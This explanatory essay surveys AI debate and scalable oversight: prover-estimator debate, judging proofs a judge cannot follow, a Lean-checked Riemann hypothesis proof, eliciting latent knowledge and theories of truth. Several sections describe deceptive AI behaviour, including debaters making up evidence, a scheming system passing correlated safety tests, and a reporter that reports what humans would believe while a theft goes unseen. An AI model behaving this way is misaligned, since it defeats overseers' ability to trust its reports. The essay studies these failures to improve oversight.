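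In the example with three levels of majorities, about 290 runs are enough to catch a lie with 99% probability. Bob can also handle many sub-claims at each step, such as 99 papers. In the earlier theorem, the factor 2^(3*q*) for 99 sub-claims has 90 digits.

Honesty is also a better strategy in this version, because the honest strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent does. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins against any Bob, and an honest Bob catches any lying Alice if they repeat the debate often enough. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which Li and colleagues expect to make training harder.

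If the human judgments are correct, the limited debaters should therefore almost always reach the same verdict as unlimited ones on questions with a stable argument whose sub-questions Alice can answer. To do substantially better, a protocol would have to use human judgment in some way other than asking for answers. Elsewhere in complexity theory, researchers have obtained stronger protocols by using the inner workings of the procedure that gives the answers. Doing this with human judgment would require something like reading the code behind it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

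The theory also assumes that training finds the right strategies. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, report the first complete trial of prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They used long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Their title refers to a failure of the incentives, although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

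### How many questions have stable arguments

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by an argument that is small or robust enough to trust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful, because scientific conclusions often rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, and a few bad studies won't overturn them. Alice can also sometimes replace a delicate argument with a stable one. For example, to defend a large program, she could supply many overlapping tests instead of a proof that every line works. Bob could then doubt any single test and still accept the argument as a whole.

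Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step. For these, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and using debate for the less precise claims. This would leave out arguments that also depend on every step but can't be formalized. For example, a criminal case might depend on a blood sample that passed through fifty people's hands, any one of whom could have spoiled it. Without other evidence, Alice would lose the debate even if all fifty had been careful.

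## A proof in concepts the judge does not have: questions beyond human understanding

The judges in the physics debates at least knew what water and pressure were, but an AI system may also have to answer questions in terms the judge does not understand. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics.

### One inference about free functors

The debaters disagree about a proof that is thousands of pages long and uses mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debate continues until only one inference is in dispute:

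1. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. Every forgetful functor is unique.
3. Every left adjoint is unique.
4. Therefore, the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

Both debaters accept the first three statements, but Alice denies the fourth. A judge who knows no category theory can see that the fourth follows from the others, and rules for Bob. Alice can't switch to denying one of the first three, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

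Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy. They ask whether people are good at checking logical statements that contain words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a statement with a hidden flaw.

The inference itself shows how that could happen. When mathematicians call a left adjoint unique, they usually mean that any two are interchangeable, not that there is only one. If "unique" means "the only one" in the last statement, the conclusion is false and Alice was right to deny it. An ideal Alice would point this out, and the judge would then have to decide whether her distinction matters, which requires some understanding of category theory.

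### The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read from beginning to end. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

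A day later, the people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They gave four reasons:

1. The formal statement, which experts had vetted, correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
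4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that a second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind it.

Lean resembles the judge in the functor example, since it applies rules to symbols without understanding what a prime number is. Both check small, easy steps that support a conclusion they could not assess directly.

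Lean checks every step of the proof, so Bob isn't needed. In the formula for ideal debate, the proof is a single statement from Alice, and Lean takes the place of H. In a debate about the same code, the judge would check only the line Bob pointed to, but would depend on his ability to find a wrong one.

Informal criticism, which is closer to debate, also played a part that month. According to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems, and they didn't need to translate the draft into Lean to find them. But if they had found none, that would have been much weaker evidence that the proof was correct than Lean's acceptance.

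### What Lean needs

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This requires a question stated in formal language and rules that everyone accepts. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof, so nobody could have tailored the statement to the answer. Few questions outside mathematics have a formal statement or agreed rules like these. For instance, there are no axioms from which to derive whether a medicine is worth its side effects.

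Even in mathematics, somebody has to understand the statement being proved. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed the four checks in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He gives an example of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The statement in the code is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

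An expert would notice that mistake immediately, but other statements are harder to check. An AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, he also counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A judge without the right concepts could therefore learn that a proof is valid without knowing what it proves.

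The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that his belief in results verified in Lean is "basically an appeal to authority". The authority is unusually good, partly because two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Lean has had a bug that affected its reliability, but checkers written by different people in different programming languages are unlikely to share a bug, while human judges often share errors.

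Lean's acceptance also doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims and proves none of them outright.

### Four ways a question can exceed the judge

| What puts the question out of reach | Example | Is there an ideal verdict? | Can the judge trust it? |
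|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A proof of thousands of pages in familiar terms | Yes | Yes, if the judge checks single steps reliably and the debaters can find any flaw |
| Unfamiliar concepts that follow fixed rules | The inference about free functors | Yes | Yes, if the words keep their meaning and the debaters don't share a false premise |
| Concepts or evidence that resist formal rules | Whether a program will be hard to maintain | Yes, but it depends heavily on the judge | Only as far as the judge has done well on similar questions |
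| No human standard for a right answer | Which of two futures full of minds unlike ours is better | Only in the sense that the judge has to pick a winner | It is unclear what the verdict could be right about |

A long argument can be hard to judge even when every step is simple. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. In theory this is enough, as it is for a novice judging a game of Go, but they suspect that in practice such a judge would make more mistakes. Real debaters may also fail to find the flaw in a long argument, as happened with the obfuscated arguments in physics.

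When concepts can't be reduced to formal rules, the judge may lack the method of reasoning as well as the concepts. Suppose someone in 1600, before mathematicians had developed probability theory, had to judge a debate about a medical trial. Alice would first have to convince the judge that her statistical method was sound. Irving and colleagues think that advanced AI systems could depend on methods equally unfamiliar to us, and that it might be impossible to convince a judge that those methods are sound.

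Defining the correct answer as the verdict has less support here than it had for the holiday, though it may seem most attractive when people have no standard of their own, because there is then no independent answer for the verdict to contradict. Unlike a judge who prefers Bali and understands that option, a judge who picks one of two unimaginable futures is reacting to a description, and might have picked the other future if the debaters had described them differently.

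### When a debater says that nobody knows

The rule that rewards justified admissions of ignorance is meant for questions that debate can't settle. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a board game that may last too long. The debaters have 100 moves to settle who would win from a given position, and Alice says that this isn't enough. They then play from that position, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob succeeds, Alice's claim of ignorance was unjustified, but if he fails, she has shown that the answer depends on later moves.

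Alice has to be able to force a long game, because the existence of long games proves little. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but researchers have constructed artificial games with more than 10⁴⁷ moves.

A claim of ignorance is much harder to test outside a game with clear rules. Suppose the question is whether a new material will crack within fifty years. Alice says it will, based on a pattern in millions of measurements that she can't explain in terms the judge knows. Bob says nobody can tell. The judge hears the same debate whether or not Alice's pattern is real. If the judge sides with Bob whenever Alice can't explain herself, the system will never report what it has learned from such patterns, but if the judge sides with Alice, she can make patterns up.

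Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, because the system would be obviously useless. But Alice might give a confident answer when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob might be unable to win by pointing this out. Irving and colleagues accept that this problem might go unnoticed. It is the more dangerous mistake, since they regard honest ignorance as fine and successful lies as potentially disastrous.

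*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) is more hopeful. It argues that debate should still be useful when it can't verify some answers, provided that judges are well calibrated, or at least that debaters can't mislead them into being confidently wrong. When well-calibrated judges are 70% sure, they are right about 70% of the time. However, researchers can measure calibration only on questions with known answers.

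### Combining evidence without a rule

A question can be hard to settle by formal rules even when the judge understands every piece of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are correlated.

They are concerned about a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. This research must produce an estimate of the probability that the new system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. They call making this estimate a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgment about it is systematically flawed. They point out that individual scientists have often judged such matters badly. For example, most 19th-century physicists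 believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

They imagine ten research papers that each suggest the new system isn't scheming but may all depend on the same assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the probability that the system is scheming is 50% before testing, and each paper reports a test that every safe system passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the system passes all ten tests and they are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming system would pass every test, the probability is about 9%.

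Debate is good at exposing a false step, but here Alice can describe each test accurately and still reach a total that is far too low. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. That doesn't solve this problem, because Alice can state the right confidence for each test and still combine them wrongly.

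Bob could object that the tests aren't independent. The judge would then have to decide how likely the assumption is to fail and which tests depend on it, and there is no agreed procedure for this. Checking the papers two at a time would not be enough. For instance, if someone flips two coins, there are three facts to record: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Ten papers form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more. Prover-estimator debate covers such combinations, but the bound on Bob's work grows exponentially.

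Breaking the question down also leaves some matters of judgment, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues think this is still worth doing if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original one, but they don't know how often they are. They also suggest having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, and scoring that agent on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from those results. People would then have fewer correlations to assess.

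### Asking for what the model knows

One response is to stop training systems on what convinces a person and try to get them to report the information they have. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. What a person will say next is accessible because we can wait and listen, but what the person is thinking may be inaccessible, even if a model has inferred it to predict the words. He also contrasts whether an argument is convincing, which is accessible, with whether it is correct, which may not be, and this contrast applies directly to debate.

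Much inaccessible knowledge resembles intuition, such as a programmer's hunch that some code will be hard to maintain. Rewarding a model for plausible explanations might not bring out this knowledge. The model could learn to report it, or to give whichever answer the trainer will like best. Christiano expects the second policy to score at least as well once the model understands its training, and he doubts that debate or amplification alone can be enough.

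In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the plans by the predicted video. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict this video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

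Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on questions whose answers people can check:

- **The direct translator** converts what the system represents about the vault into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

If the theft leaves every observer believing the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. If even the best debate would not correct that belief, anyone who defines the correct answer as what people would endorse must accept the human simulator's answer.

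Debate might prevent this by teaching people whatever they need to detect the theft. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and amplification work as well as possible, and still find a counterexample. The system learned about the world through gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a neural network during training. Learning the same things in a form that people understand might require much more computation. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The human simulator could then imitate the best-informed people the developers can train, pass every test, and miss a theft that exploits physics these people haven't learned.

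They also consider letting people adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. In the worst case, this model has no parts that correspond to "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to predict the videos without being able to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

The report doesn't solve the problem, and it covers only questions with unambiguous answers, leaving out borderline cases and deeply confusing situations. A solution would therefore help with facts that people understand but can't detect. It would help less with comparing two futures full of unfamiliar minds, because a translator needs a human concept to translate into.

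### The ideal judge in amplified oversight

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods in which AI helps people supervise AI, with debate as the prototype. The goal is to approximate the judgment of an idealized human judge who understands all the AI's reasons for an output and has unlimited ability to reflect.

Unlike an ordinary debate judge, the ideal judge of the functor proof would understand category theory, and the ideal judge of a plan for the vault would know about the tampering if it was part of the reason for the plan. This standard therefore presupposes the knowledge that Christiano and colleagues are trying to extract. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes a similar connection in its mathematical model, where one way to amplify a person is to give them a translation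 of the AI's concepts, roughly in the spirit of eliciting latent knowledge. With this translation, the person's feedback is no longer ambiguous.

Understanding the AI's reasons doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because the reasons may be bad. If the AI has misread the evidence about the new material, the ideal judge knows exactly how it reached its conclusion but may not have the measurements that would reveal the error. It is also unclear whether a person could absorb concepts very different from any human ones and still judge as that person would. The same doubt applies to other definitions that idealize a person's values.

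Giving real judges more of the AI's reasons can make them less careful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of helping people check facts in AI outputs. People relied too much on an AI assistant that displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence.

### Truth as the result of ideal inquiry

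Philosophers have tried to define truth in a similar way. In 1878, Charles Peirce described the truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates will eventually agree. Hilary Putnam proposed a related view in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), that a true statement is one people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to a frictionless surface, which engineers can approach but never build.

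The comparison with debate is an interpretation that Irving and colleagues do not make themselves. Replacing ideal inquiry with ideal debate gives the reading on which the verdict defines the correct answer. Peirce's version is more plausible for the functor proof, because his investigators can spend generations learning category theory and doing experiments, while a debate judge must decide using the concepts they already have and whatever the debaters can explain in the time available.

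Some facts seem beyond the reach of any inquiry. The number of people who sneezed in Rome on the day Caesar died was either odd or even, but no record of it survives. Peirce considered forgotten facts of this sort and replied that, for any clear question, it is unreasonable to assume that enough investigation would fail to settle it. In a debate over this question, whoever admitted ignorance should win. If the verdict defined the correct answer, neither "odd" nor "even" would then be correct.

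In 1963, the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that creates a deeper problem. Suppose the number was odd, and that nobody will ever know this. Then the following statement is true:

"The number was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was."

Nobody could know this statement. To know it, a person would have to know that the number was odd, which would make the second half false. So if every truth can be known, no statement of this form is true. It follows that every truth is known by somebody at some time, which is absurd.

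The argument also works for debate if we replace "knows" with "endorses after ideal debate". A judge who endorsed the first half of the statement would make the second half false. So if each correct answer had to be one that a judge could endorse while it remained correct, each correct answer would have to be endorsed by some judge at some point.

Defenders of such theories can limit them to statements that don't lead to this contradiction, as the philosopher Neil Tennant proposed. The restriction might not matter much to a developer, since few users ask about statements like Fitch's. But the definition would then cover only some questions, and we would need another explanation of correctness for the rest.

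Putnam abandoned his definition in the 1990s. He came to think that some statements, such as "there are no intelligent extraterrestrials", could be true even if nobody could ever be justified in accepting them. Similarly, if a thief took the diamond from the vault and left no evidence, then on Putnam's later view the diamond would be gone even if no debate could convince a judge of it.
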